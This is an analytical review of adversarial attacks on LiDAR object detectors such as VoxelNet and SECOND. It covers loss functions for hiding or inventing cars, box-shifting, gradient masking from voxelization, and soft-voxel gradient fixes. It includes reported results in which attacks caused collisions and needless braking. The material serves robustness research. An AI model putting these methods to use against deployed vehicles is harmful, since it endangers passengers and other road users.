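To lower a car's score from 0.9 to 0.15, the attacker has to reduce the sum a by 3.93, from 2.20 to −1.73. That target is realistic for hiding a car, since Chandorkar and colleagues report that planning software typically accepts boxes with scores down to 0.10 or 0.15.

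A simplified calculation shows how small changes can add up to that much. A car 3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide covers 156 cells of VoxelNet's map, which hold about 20,000 numbers at 128 channels per cell. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers and the attacker can change each one by up to 0.1. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change to lower the sum, an average absolute weight of only 0.002 is enough to make the detector miss the car.

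With random signs, the changes mostly cancel. They typically shift the sum by about 0.03, which moves a score of 0.9 by less than half a percentage point. Real networks aren't linear, so these numbers are only illustrative, but Tu, Wang and colleagues found that random noise within their attack's limit had no effect on detection.

Non-maximum suppression makes hiding a car different from inventing one, because a real car usually has several candidate boxes, or proposals. VoxelNet's anchors for cars are 40 centimetres apart, and during training an anchor matches a car if their IoU, viewed from above, exceeds 0.6. A car that is the same size as the anchors and lines up exactly with one of them matches five. If an attack suppresses only the best proposal, non-maximum suppression keeps the next best, and the detector still reports the car.

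Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed objects that hide a car when placed on its roof. They found that they had to suppress every proposal with a score above 0.1 and an IoU above 0.1 with the true box. But to invent a car, an attacker needs only one proposal to pass the confidence threshold.

### The loss for both mistakes

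*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026), a study of shared features, gives the attacker both aims: concealing real objects and inducing false ones. An attacker who only wants to hide objects can use a simple loss. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) minimises the mean score over the set P of anchors that match real objects:

$$L_{\text{rem}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a\in P}\sigma(s_a),$$

where s_a is the raw score of anchor a before the sigmoid. To invent an object, an attacker could instead maximise the score of an anchor in the background.

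The 2021 loss by Tu and colleagues covers both cases. For each proposal, let z be the clean output and z′ the output under attack, with class scores p and p′. Let u be the class with the highest clean score, which may be "background", and v the object class with the highest score. The loss for one proposal is

$$\ell(z',z)=\begin{cases}-\log(1-p'_u)\cdot\text{IoU}(z',z) & \text{if } u \text{ is an object class and } p_u>\tau^+,\\[4pt] \lambda\,(p'_v)^{\gamma}\,\log(1-p'_v) & \text{if } u \text{ is background and } p_u>\tau^-,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

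The attack sums this loss over all proposals and uses PGD to find the δ that minimises the total, with no entry of δ larger than ε = 0.1. The extra minus sign in the second line of the published formula is almost certainly a misprint, because minimising that version would lower the false object's score, while the paper's text describes raising it.

**Hiding an object.** The first line applies to proposals that the clean detector assigns to an object class with a score above τ⁺ = 0.3. The attack can reduce this loss by lowering the score, which shrinks the logarithm, by moving the box away from its clean position, which shrinks the IoU factor, or by doing both. If a car has a score of 0.9 and its box hasn't moved, the loss is 2.30. Lowering the score to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.69, while keeping the score at 0.9 and moving the box until the IoU is 0.6 reduces it to 1.38.

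**Inventing an object.** The second line applies to proposals that the clean detector classifies as background with a score above τ⁻ = 0.7. Since log(1 − p′) is negative and falls without limit as p′ approaches 1, minimising this line raises the score of the false object. The weight λ = 0.2 reduces this line's influence relative to the first, possibly because background proposals vastly outnumber the others.

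The exponent γ, which Tu and colleagues set to 1, focuses the attack on the background proposals that already look most like an object. They borrowed this term from focal loss, which focuses training on hard examples. This focus suits the attack because one strong false box per area is enough, and non-maximum suppression would delete weaker boxes that overlap it.

The loss compares z′ with z instead of with the true boxes, so the attacker doesn't need labels. The target therefore includes the clean detector's mistakes. If the detector already reports a nonexistent car, the first line removes it, which makes the detector's output more accurate.

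The negative of the training loss would be a simpler choice, but it works less well for hiding objects. The table shows why. It lists the absolute slope of each loss with respect to the score, with the box in its clean position and the factor λ left out.

| Score under attack | Hiding, 2021 loss | Hiding, negative training loss | Inventing, 2021 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
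| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

The 2021 loss acts most strongly on proposals with high scores, which survive non-maximum suppression, whereas the negative training loss acts most strongly on low-scoring proposals that the detector would mostly discard anyway. In a test with two vehicles, one of them the attacker, the 2021 loss cut AP from 82.2 to 7.6, while the negative training loss cut it only to 20.8.

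### Missed, although the detector still reports it

The IoU factor matters because a car can count as missed while its score stays high. Suppose the predicted box has the correct size, height and rotation, but lies a distance s too far forward. If the car's length is ℓ, the boxes share ℓ − s of their length and together cover ℓ + s, so

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\ell-s}{\ell+s}.$$

Setting this equal to the required IoU, T, gives the shift at which the match fails:

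$$s=\ell\,\frac{1-T}{1+T}.$$

For a sideways shift, the width replaces the length. These are the results for VoxelNet's anchor sizes and KITTI's thresholds.

| Object | Required IoU | Shift lengthwise | Shift sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 3.9 × 1.6 m | 0.7 | 0.69 m | 0.28 m |
| Pedestrian, 0.8 × 0.6 m | 0.5 | 0.27 m | 0.20 m |

Errors in different directions combine. A car box that is 40 centimetres too far forward and 15 centimetres too far to one side has an IoU of 0.685, which is below the required 0.7. Neither error alone would make it fail. A rotation of about 17 degrees also makes the box fail, even if its centre is correct. Rotating the box may be an easy way for an attack to succeed, since Chandorkar and colleagues found on nuScenes that rotation was especially sensitive to attacks, even for objects that were still detected.

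The clean box is rarely perfect. If it is already 18 centimetres off to one side, its IoU is 0.8, and a further shift of 10 or 11 centimetres in the same direction is enough.

A pedestrian's box doesn't have to move as far as a car's before the detection is lost, but this doesn't by itself make pedestrians easier to attack. VoxelNet expresses horizontal position in units of the anchor's diagonal, which is 1 metre for a pedestrian and 4.2 metres for a car. The sideways shift needed to lose a pedestrian is therefore a change of 0.20 in the network's output, compared with 0.07 for a car.

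An attack can also shift the detected box without moving any proposal. Suppose a detector has a well-placed proposal with a score of 0.85 and another, 0.8 metres further forward, with a score of 0.80. Their IoU is 0.66. If the attack raises the second score to 0.90, non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the badly placed box and deletes the good one. The car then counts as missed, although the detector reports a car with more confidence than before.

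Moving a box by a chosen amount takes more control. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, point out that an attacker can't do this just by hiding a car and inventing another a metre away. The two boxes overlap, so the gradients for hiding and inventing conflict in the shared area.

*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared losses that displace the box with losses that lower its score. The attacks used objects on car roofs, so the results concern changed points, but the losses apply to the detector's output in the same way when features are changed. Against PointPillars, a loss that only reduced the IoU cut 3D AP by 43% and bird's-eye-view AP by 16%. A loss that lowered the score, weighted by IoU, cut them by 47% and 26%. Lowering the score generally worked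 better, although the choice made almost no difference against Voxel R-CNN, another voxel-based detector.

With both losses, AP fell much further in 3D than in bird's-eye view. This suggests that many boxes still matched the car's outline on the ground but had the wrong height or vertical position. A vertical error of 28 centimetres is enough to fail the 3D test for a car 1.56 metres high. Much of the attack's measured success in 3D may therefore come from cars that the detector still located roughly correctly.

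An attack reported to make cars invisible may have only moved some of their boxes. In their 2020 rooftop study, Tu and colleagues report an 80% success rate at hiding cars, measured at an IoU of 0.7. Their loss targets scores, so many of these cars probably did disappear from the output, but the figure could also include cars whose boxes had only moved. If the required IoU were 0.1, a box would have to move 3.2 metres lengthwise or 1.3 metres sideways for the car to count as missed.

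### What the errors can do to driving

If the detector misses a car ahead, the planning software may not brake, and the vehicle may hit the car. If the detector reports a car that isn't there, the vehicle may brake hard and be hit from behind. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on shared sensor data with three real vehicles running Baidu's Apollo driving software. The attacks triggered both collisions and emergency braking.

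Shifting another car's bounding box towards the vehicle's own lane can make that car appear to cut in, while shifting it away can hide a real approach. Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested both shifts in a driving simulator with an attack that moves boxes by at most half a metre per frame. Shifts into the lane caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios, and shifts away raised the risk of collision in 40%.

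Errors in a single frame usually matter much less than errors repeated over many frames. At 50 kilometres an hour and ten scans a second, a car travels 1.4 metres between scans, and tracking software can often bridge a gap that short. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that an error in one frame is not enough to cause unsafe behaviour, so their attack repeats the shift until the tracker and the motion prediction follow it. They also argue that errors far from the vehicle rarely affect its driving.

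In both driving studies, the attacker controls a vehicle that shares data with the victim. Abraha and colleagues perturbed the voxel features inside a single detector and measured only its detection accuracy, so their results don't show how a car would respond.

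## Why do attacks on points lose force at the voxel grid?

To find the direction that raises the detector's loss, PGD relies on backpropagation, which multiplies slopes step by step from the output back to the input. In a voxel-based detector, one of those steps has no useful slope. The software finds a point's voxel by dividing each coordinate by the voxel's width w and rounding down:

$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{x}{w}\right\rfloor.$$

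With 5-centimetre voxels, every x-coordinate from 10.00 up to 10.05 metres gives the voxel index k = 200, so the slope of k is zero within that range. At 10.05 metres, k jumps to 201 and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation therefore treats the voxel's index as a constant.

A point's position affects the detector in two ways. It determines which voxel the point belongs to, and so where the feature sits in the grid. It is also included in the feature as a coordinate. Gradients reach the points only through this coordinate.

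### What each encoder passes back

Moving one of a voxel's n points shifts the average F by 1/n as much, so with the mean encoder the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}=\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial F}.$$

The gradient is the same for every point in a voxel, so PGD shifts them all identically. Zhang and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack because PGD can't perturb the points individually.

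The gradient shared by points in a voxel seems a weak explanation as long as the points stay in that voxel. The feature then depends only on their average, and moving them all the same way is the most efficient way to shift it. Many small voxels also contain only one point, so no gradient is shared. The shared gradient matters more near a voxel boundary, where an attacker might want to push one point across while keeping its neighbours inside.

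With a learned encoder, which keeps the maximum g_c in each channel c, the gradient includes only the channels that the point sets:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}=\sum_{c\,:\,i\text{ sets }c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_c}\,\frac{\partial f_{i,c}}{\partial p_i}.$$

Take the earlier voxel with points at x = 10.01, 10.03 and 10.04 metres. The point at 10.04 set channel A, which rises by 100 per metre, and the point at 10.01 set channel B, which falls by 100 per metre. If the loss has slope a with respect to A and b with respect to B, the three points receive these gradients:

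| Point | Mean encoder | Toy learned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| x = 10.01 | one third of the slope for F | −100b |
| x = 10.03 | one third of the slope for F | 0 |
| x = 10.04 | one third of the slope for F | 100a |

PGD would not move the middle point, although moving it past 10.04 would change channel A. In the real VoxelNet encoder, the middle point would still get some gradient through the centroid.

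Neither formula accounts for the voxel's walls. Suppose the third point moves 3 centimetres, from 10.04 to 10.07. The mean encoder's gradient predicts that the average will rise by 1 centimetre, from 10.027 to 10.037. But the voxel ends at 10.05, so the point leaves it, and the feature falls to 10.02, the average of the two remaining points, instead of rising. The next voxel, which was empty, now has a feature of 10.07, and the sparse convolutions have a new location to process.

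Taking smaller steps doesn't solve this. With a limit of 10 centimetres, Zhang and colleagues' PGD attack moves points by about 3 millimetres per step. The gradient may be accurate for most of those steps, but it doesn't indicate whether a voxel boundary is close or what would happen if a point crossed it.

### Three versions of the same attack

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on SECOND, using KITTI scans, a mean encoder and voxels 5 cm long, 5 cm wide and 10 cm high. They ran the attack in three ways. In the first, they changed the points' coordinates but kept every point in its original voxel. In the second, they re-voxelized the changed points, as a detector would with a new scan. In the third, they also reversed the sign of the gradient, so that each step should have helped the detector. The table gives the mAP ratios under PGD, in per cent.

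| Limit per point | No re-voxelization | Re-voxelization | Re-voxelization, reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 99.98 | 99.63 | 99.58 |
| 1 cm | 99.60 | 101.26 | 97.67 |
| 3 cm | 99.47 | 99.71 | 95.12 |
| 5 cm | 99.35 | 101.78 | 91.95 |
| 7 cm | 99.20 | 103.19 | 85.74 |
| 10 cm | 98.63 | 93.77 | 70.80 |

The attack barely works without re-voxelization. Zhang and colleagues also tried the one-step fast gradient method and MI-FGM, an iterative method that carries part of each step into the next. The ratio never fell below 98.4% with these methods either.

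This version is effectively a direct feature attack limited to each feature's three coordinates. At 10 centimetres, the average position in a feature can be two voxels away from the feature's own voxel, yet SECOND still detects nearly all the objects it did before. The detector apparently relies much more on which voxels are occupied than on the exact coordinates inside them. The gradient therefore guides the attacker only in changing the coordinates, which matter less. The experiment doesn't rule out stronger direct attacks that make larger changes or also alter the intensity.

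**With re-voxelization**, the attack can improve the detector. SECOND's mAP on clean scans is 69.64, so a ratio of 103.19% means about 71.9.

Reversing the gradient makes the attack effective. With a limit of 10 centimetres, it lowers the mAP to 49.30, and raising the limit always makes it stronger. Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in two other voxel-based detectors, Voxel R-CNN and Part-A², and used the reversed gradient in their later experiments.

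### Does re-voxelization destroy the pattern?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that re-voxelization breaks up an unnatural pattern that the attack creates in the points. This could explain why the ordinary attack is weak, but not why reversing the perturbation makes it so much stronger. If re-voxelization only scrambled the pattern, a perturbation and its opposite should do about the same damage, but at 10 centimetres their mAP ratios differ by 23 percentage points. The gradient evidently still carries information about the re-voxelized scan, but with the wrong sign.

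The three-point example shows how a sign can flip when one point crosses a wall, but it can't fully explain the reversal because the mean encoder moves all three points together. If they all move 3 centimetres, they end up at 10.04, 10.06 and 10.07, and the average in the old voxel rises from 10.027 to 10.04, as the gradient predicts. Zhang and colleagues found the reversal by experiment and don't explain why the sign is wrong.

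If their explanation is correct, the ordinary attack should become stronger with larger voxels, because fewer points should cross a voxel wall. To test this, they repeated the 10-centimetre attack with four voxel sizes. The second column below is a rough calculation of how many points would leave their voxel if the points were evenly distributed and all moved the full 10 centimetres along one horizontal axis.

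| Voxel size (length × width × height) | Points that leave | mAP ratio, ordinary gradient | mAP ratio, reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 × 10 cm | all | 93.77 | 70.80 |
| 10 × 10 × 20 cm | all | 101.10 | 74.23 |
| 16 × 16 × 40 cm | 63% | 93.61 | 97.37 |
| 20 × 20 × 40 cm | 50% | 89.55 | 101.78 |

The ordinary PGD attack gets weaker as voxels grow from 5 to 10 centimetres and stronger above that, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it works better with larger voxels holds only from 10 centimetres upwards. The fast gradient method and MI-FGM are also weakest at 10 centimetres, so the pattern is probably not specific to PGD. However, each voxel size requires a separately trained detector, which could account for some of the difference.

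The reversed attack fits the wall-crossing explanation better. It works well at the two voxel sizes where every point could leave its voxel, and loses nearly all its force once a good share of the points would stay inside. With 20-centimetre voxels, the two attacks swap effects. The ordinary one does damage, as expected from the theory of PGD, and the reversed one helps the detector.

### Points crafted on other networks

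SECOND may be less robust than its mAP ratio of 70.80% suggests. Zhang and colleagues tested this by crafting points on seven other detectors, again with a limit of 10 centimetres, and giving them to SECOND. Points from five of the seven did more damage than points crafted on SECOND itself. Points from the two point-based detectors, 3DSSD and PointRCNN, did the most damage, lowering SECOND's ratio to 54.04% and 49.77% respectively.

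They also used a semantic segmentation network with the structure of PointNet++, which also processes raw points. It labels every point as road, car and so on but doesn't predict boxes. PGD on this network lowered SECOND's ratio to 48.09%, and MI-FGM lowered it to 41.92%. Even a single step of the fast gradient method lowered the ratio to 59.35%, more damage than 40 steps of PGD did with SECOND's own reversed gradients.

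These results are also evidence against the idea that re-voxelization generally destroys adversarial patterns. SECOND voxelizes the points crafted on PointRCNN, and they still halve its accuracy. The weakness of attacks crafted on SECOND must lie mainly in how an attacker uses its gradients to choose the changes. Those gradients don't capture the effect of moving a point across a voxel boundary. Point-based networks have no such boundaries, and their gradients can give each point its own direction. The resulting changes probably distort the shapes of objects in ways that also alter which voxels are occupied.

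A detector's robustness depends on the strongest possible attack, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound on it. For SECOND at 10 centimetres, these experiments give a bound of 41.92%, and an attack designed for its voxel grid might lower it further. Zhang and colleagues still judge voxel-based detectors to be generally more robust than point-based ones, since PointRCNN falls to 14.44% under an attack that uses its own gradients. That comparison may overstate SECOND's relative robustness, because the attacker had useful gradients only for PointRCNN.

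### Gradient masking

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The model has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They call one kind of masking shattered gradients, which occurs when a non-differentiable operation makes the gradient missing or wrong. Voxelization fits that description, although engineers introduced it to make convolution possible, not to stop attacks.

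Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. Three of them can be checked against the SECOND results at a glance.

| Warning sign | Ordinary gradient | Reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | yes: 91.58% against 93.77% | no: 83.03% against 70.80% |
| A larger limit does not make the attack stronger | yes: 99.71% at 3 cm, 103.19% at 7 cm | no: the ratio falls at every increase |
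| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | yes: 49.77% against 93.77% | yes: 49.77% against 70.80% |

Reversing the gradient removes the first two signs but not the third, so even the reversed attack is missing something.

Gradient masking can be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high accuracy under white-box attack and fair accuracy under black-box attack as a mixture of masking and real robustness. SECOND seems to have both, but its accuracy under the transferred points is low enough that masking may account for much of its apparent robustness.

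Athalye and colleagues also describe a remedy called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the network normally but, when calculating the gradient, replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it can still find adversarial examples. For voxelization, the difficulty is choosing the smooth function.

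### Soft membership in a voxel

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* when they attacked the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software. The detector divides the scene into vertical cells and computes eight hand-crafted features for each, including the number of points and their maximum and mean height. The number of points doesn't change when a point moves within its cell, so its gradient with respect to the point's position is zero.

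They replaced the hard assignment with a soft one. Each point belongs partly to the eight nearest 3D cells, with weights that depend on its distance from their centres. Along one axis, the weight of a point at x in a cell with centre c and width w is

$$s(x)=1-\frac{|x-c|}{w}$$

if the point is less than one width from the centre, and zero otherwise. In 3D, the weight is the product of the three one-axis weights, which is called trilinear interpolation.

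In the earlier example, the voxel's centre is at 10.025 metres. The point at 10.04 has a weight of 0.7 in that voxel and 0.3 in the next. If it moves to 10.07, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9. Because the weights change gradually, the gradient now reflects the point's move from one voxel to the other.

The drawback is that the soft grid differs from the real one. The three points have a total weight of 2.3 in their voxel instead of 3, and the next voxel has a weight of 0.4 although it is empty. Cao and colleagues found that this mismatch made objects optimized on the soft grid less effective on the real one. They therefore switched to a steeper function based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which is nearly flat inside a cell and changes quickly at the wall. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), a follow-up on attacks against combined camera and LiDAR detection, gives an example in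 which a point in a cell of width 1 has a trilinear weight of only 0.504 in its own cell, but a tanh weight of 1.0.

A steep function also gives points in the middle of a voxel almost no gradient to indicate that leaving it would have an effect. With the tanh setting that Cao and colleagues report, the slope at a wall is about 40,000 times the slope 1.5 centimetres inside a 5-centimetre voxel. They also tried blending a steep function with a gradual one, with an adjustable balance between accuracy and usable gradients.

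The 2021 follow-up shows that soft membership is enough to calculate most hand-crafted cell features, including occupancy and the maximum, minimum and mean of the points' heights. The same approach works for a mean encoder. If s_i is the weight of point i, the soft average and its slope along one axis are

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i s_i},\qquad \frac{\partial \hat F}{\partial x_i}=\frac{s_i+s_i'\,(x_i-\hat F)}{\sum_j s_j},$$

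where s_i′ is the slope of the weight. The first term in the numerator is the ordinary effect of moving a point that stays in the voxel. The second is the effect of its gradual departure, which hard voxelization leaves out.

For the point at 10.04, trilinear weights give 0.30 for the first part and −0.11 for the second, for a total of 0.19. With the steeper tanh weights, the total for a point 1 millimetre inside the wall is about −1.1. The gradient then has the correct sign, because pushing the point outwards lowers the average, as it did when the third point moved to 10.07.

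Cao and colleagues used their soft grid to design solid objects that Apollo fails to detect. They compared this white-box gradient method with a black-box method that repeatedly makes random changes to 3D shapes and keeps the best ones. In simulation, with 45 combinations of position and orientation, the gradient method hid a 50-centimetre object in 32 cases and the random search in 28. For a 75-centimetre object, the counts were 23 and 16. The gradient method did better, as expected, but with only 45 cases the margins are too small to show how much the soft grid improves an attack.

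### Gradients for empty voxels

Soft features solve only part of the problem in a detector with sparse convolutions, because moving a point can also change which locations the network processes. The attacker calculates a step for the current set of occupied voxels, but the step itself changes that set. Tao, Duan and colleagues call this a lagged gradient.

Their solution, which Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, apply to several kinds of network, starts by writing a convolution's output as o · Φ. Here Φ is the usual weighted sum, and o is 1 if the central voxel is occupied and 0 if it is empty. Ordinary backpropagation treats o as a constant. Letting it vary with a point's position x gives

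$$\frac{\partial (o\,\Phi)}{\partial x}=o\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}+\Phi\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}.$$

The second term is the effect of switching a convolution on or off. To make it usable, Tao and colleagues replace o with a soft occupancy. Each nearby point gets a membership value r between 0 and 1 from a steep sigmoid function, and the voxel's occupancy is

$$\hat o = 1-\prod_i (1-r_i).$$

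Two points with memberships of 0.5 and 0.2 give an occupancy of 0.6. The attack also has to include empty voxels that a point could enter in the next step, but the number of voxels grows less than fourfold.

Including the occupancy term in the gradients can make an attack much stronger. One experiment attacked a segmentation network with 2-centimetre voxels on ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes. On clean data, the network's mean IoU between predicted and true labels over all classes was 72.22. When points could move at most 1 centimetre along each axis, an attack using ordinary gradients reduced this score to 55.51, while one using gradients that included the occupancy term reduced it to 10.87.

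*Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (Tao, Duan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, includes a baseline that moves points randomly. On ScanNet, the score was 70.07 when movements were limited to 1 centimetre, 57.30 at 2 centimetres and 15.58 at 5. The sharp drop begins when the limit reaches the width of a voxel, so moving points across voxel boundaries can lower the score even without gradient guidance. SECOND seems much less sensitive to this, since moving points by up to 7 centimetres through its 5-centimetre voxels didn't lower its accuracy unless the gradient was reversed.

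The choice of smooth function matters as much here as it did for Cao and colleagues. In the same ScanNet test at 1 centimetre, an occupancy based on bilinear interpolation reduced the score only to 60.21, a weaker attack than using ordinary gradients that ignore occupancy. Tao and colleagues' sigmoid follows the hard voxel boundaries more closely. They also use the soft occupancy to calculate the output because it worked better for them, whereas Athalye and colleagues found that smoothing both the output calculation and the gradients could make an attack far less effective.

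It is unclear how much this method would help against SECOND, because Tao and colleagues tested it on segmentation and classification, not detection. On SemanticKITTI, which consists of LiDAR scans from driving, the occupancy term made little difference. At 1 centimetre, the score fell to 29.13 with it and 29.77 without it. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the features, which include the points' coordinates on SemanticKITTI but only colours on ScanNet. Ordinary gradients can therefore already reach the points on SemanticKITTI.

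SECOND's features also include coordinates, which suggests that the occupancy term would bring a small gain. But the SemanticKITTI network had larger cells, 10 centimetres deep and 19 centimetres high, so moving a point by 1 centimetre rarely puts it in a different cell. Ordinary gradients also worked well on that network but not on SECOND. The occupancy term could matter more for SECOND because its output depends heavily on which voxels are occupied.

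Some differentiable voxelizations don't give the attacker this information. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025) trains a network to choose where a LiDAR should scan, which requires gradients to pass through the voxel grid. It voxelizes normally, then gives each point a scaled copy of the gradient of the voxel with the nearest centre, which in a regular grid is the voxel containing the point. All points in a voxel therefore share one gradient, as with the mean encoder, and that gradient contains no information about crossing a voxel wall.

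Besides voxelization, the second stage of two-stage detectors, which refines the boxes, is also an obstacle. Cheng and colleagues report that backpropagation through it remains difficult.

Adding a perturbation after the encoder, as Abraha and colleagues do, avoids the voxelization step. But a perturbation added only to existing voxel features can't change which voxels are occupied, and SECOND's results suggest that the detector relies most on occupancy.

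## What does a network trained to perturb voxel features achieve?

Abraha and colleagues train a small neural network that takes in a scan's voxel features and outputs the perturbation to add to them, instead of searching for a new perturbation for every scan. On KITTI, this network made SECOND worse at detecting pedestrians and cyclists but barely affected its detection of cars. On nuScenes, it did more damage to CenterPoint, above all to its detection of traffic barriers.

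### Where the added network sits

Both detectors are pretrained models with a mean encoder, so the attack changes averaged coordinates and intensities, not learned features. If F is the list of voxel features and N the added network, the sparse convolutions receive

$$F' = F + N(F).$$

Suppose a voxel on a pedestrian has the feature (12.03, −2.41, −0.62, 0.31), an average position in metres followed by an average intensity. If N outputs (0.012, −0.008, 0.004, −0.030), the convolutions receive (12.042, −2.418, −0.616, 0.280). This moves the average position by 1.5 centimetres and lowers the average intensity by about a tenth.

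N changes only the voxel's features, so the voxel stays where it was. MMDetection3D's *API Documentation* lists voxel features and voxel coordinates as two separate inputs to the sparse encoder.

The attack therefore resembles the point attack without re-voxelization that Zhang and colleagues tried on SECOND with little success. N can also change the intensity, which their attack left unchanged.

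### Eight layers that process one voxel at a time

N has eight convolutional layers with a filter size of one, so each layer combines channels only within each voxel. On KITTI, the input has 4 channels and the successive layers output 4, 8, 16, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 4 channels. On nuScenes, the input also includes the timestamp, which the attack leaves unchanged. Batch normalization and a ReLU follow each layer except the last.

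Before the first layer, instance normalization rescales each channel by its mean and spread. Other voxels influence the result only through these statistics.

N therefore has no information about shapes. In effect, training produces a fixed rule that turns a voxel's position and intensity into a small shift, and two voxels that match in both get nearly the same perturbation even if one belongs to a pedestrian and the other to a lamp post. Abraha and colleagues write that N learns to exploit the detector's reliance on geometric patterns, but it would have to do so without any input describing a pattern larger than one voxel. A network that also processed neighbouring voxels could tailor its changes to individual objects and might do more damage.

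The size of N is unclear. The listed layers have

$$16+32+128+512+512+128+32+16 = 1{,}376$$

weights, and biases and normalization parameters bring the total to less than 1,700. The paper gives about 48,000 parameters. Its memory estimate of 200 kilobytes fits that number, since 48,000 four-byte numbers take up 192 kilobytes. But its estimate of 28 million operations per scan fits 1,376 weights applied to 20,000 voxels. Either the experiments used a much larger network than the paper describes, or the parameter count is wrong. The code is public, so anyone repeating the experiment can check.

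### The training objective

SECOND's own training loss adds up three errors:

$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{class}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{direction}} + 2\,L_{\text{box}}.$$

The first is for wrong classes, the second for boxes that face the wrong way and the third for wrong positions, sizes and angles. N's training minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{det}} + 3\,L_{\text{intensity}} + 10\,L_{\text{bias}} + 10\,L_{\text{imbalance}}.$$

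The minus sign rewards N for raising the detector's loss. The other three terms are penalties on the perturbation. Write p for the perturbation of one voxel, P for the set of all perturbations in a scan, and p̄ for their mean, which has D components (4 on KITTI, 5 on nuScenes). The penalties are

$$L_{\text{intensity}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\lVert p\rVert_2,\qquad L_{\text{bias}}=\lVert\bar p\rVert_2,\qquad L_{\text{imbalance}}=\sigma\{|\bar p_1|,\dots,|\bar p_D|\},$$

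where σ is the standard deviation.

**Intensity** here means the strength of the perturbation, not of the laser echo. The intensity term is the average size of a perturbation. A mean size of 0.02 adds 0.06 to the objective, so the perturbation improves the objective if it raises the detection loss by more than 0.06. The paper describes the penalty as quadratic and tolerant of occasional large perturbations, but it tolerates them because, as defined, it is linear. A quadratic penalty would penalize large perturbations more heavily.

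**Bias** is the size of the mean perturbation. Without this term, N could shift the whole scene in one direction, so that objects no longer lined up with their labelled boxes. That would raise the loss but reveal little about the detector.

**Imbalance** is meant to stop N from concentrating its changes in one channel, but it can't, because it depends only on the mean perturbation. When the mean is zero, imbalance is zero too, however uneven the individual changes are. The table gives the weighted penalties for three perturbations on KITTI.

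| Perturbation | 3 × intensity | 10 × bias | 10 × imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x rises by 0.05 in every voxel | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| x rises by 0.05 in half the voxels and falls by 0.05 in the rest | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| echo intensity rises by 0.05 in half the voxels and falls by 0.05 in the rest | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The last two perturbations each use a single channel, but the imbalance term doesn't penalise them. The imbalance term can also never exceed half the bias term, so it mostly repeats the bias penalty. The objective doesn't prevent N from making most of its changes in the echo intensity.

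A mean of zero over the whole scan doesn't make the perturbation resemble sensor noise, although Abraha and colleagues give this resemblance as a reason for the bias term. The network N can still shift all the voxels of a pedestrian to the left as long as it shifts others to the right. Neighbouring voxels with similar intensities will probably get similar shifts, because N computes the shifts from nearly the same numbers.

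In Tu and colleagues' experiments with shared feature maps, the negative of the training loss was also the weaker choice, so a different loss might have made N more damaging.

Training ran for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on 3,712 KITTI scans for SECOND and 28,130 nuScenes scans for CenterPoint. The learning rate was 0.001 on KITTI and 0.00005 on nuScenes, and an additional weight on the adversarial part was 0.5 on KITTI and 0.05 on nuScenes. On KITTI, the training code could also multiply the adversarial part by up to four.

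The paper is inconsistent about whether the detector changed while N was trained. Its overview describes the detector's weights as frozen, but its cost analysis describes training that alternates between updating N to raise the loss and updating the detector to lower it. If the detector did change, part of the measured drop could come from its new weights. Evaluating the final detector with N's output set to zero would have shown whether it did.

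### What "gradient-free" means

Abraha and colleagues call their method gradient-free at inference time, meaning that using the trained network requires no gradients. But training the network is an ordinary white-box procedure that uses the detector's gradients and labelled scans.

After training, N needs no gradients or labels. It produces the perturbation for a new scan in one forward pass, which takes 1.2 to 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for the detector. PGD with 40 steps runs the detector 40 times and backpropagates through it each time. At 40 milliseconds per run, the forward passes alone would take 1.6 seconds.

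Chandorkar and colleagues describe the method simply as a gradient-free attack. This term is easy to misread because it often refers to black-box attacks that search for a perturbation by trial and error.

N is faster than PGD but less flexible. PGD can choose any perturbation within its limit for each scan, whereas N applies one rule to all scans. With the same limit and a perfect search, choosing a perturbation separately for each scan would do at least as much damage as N. The trained rule has the advantage of working on scans outside its training set, as the validation results show.

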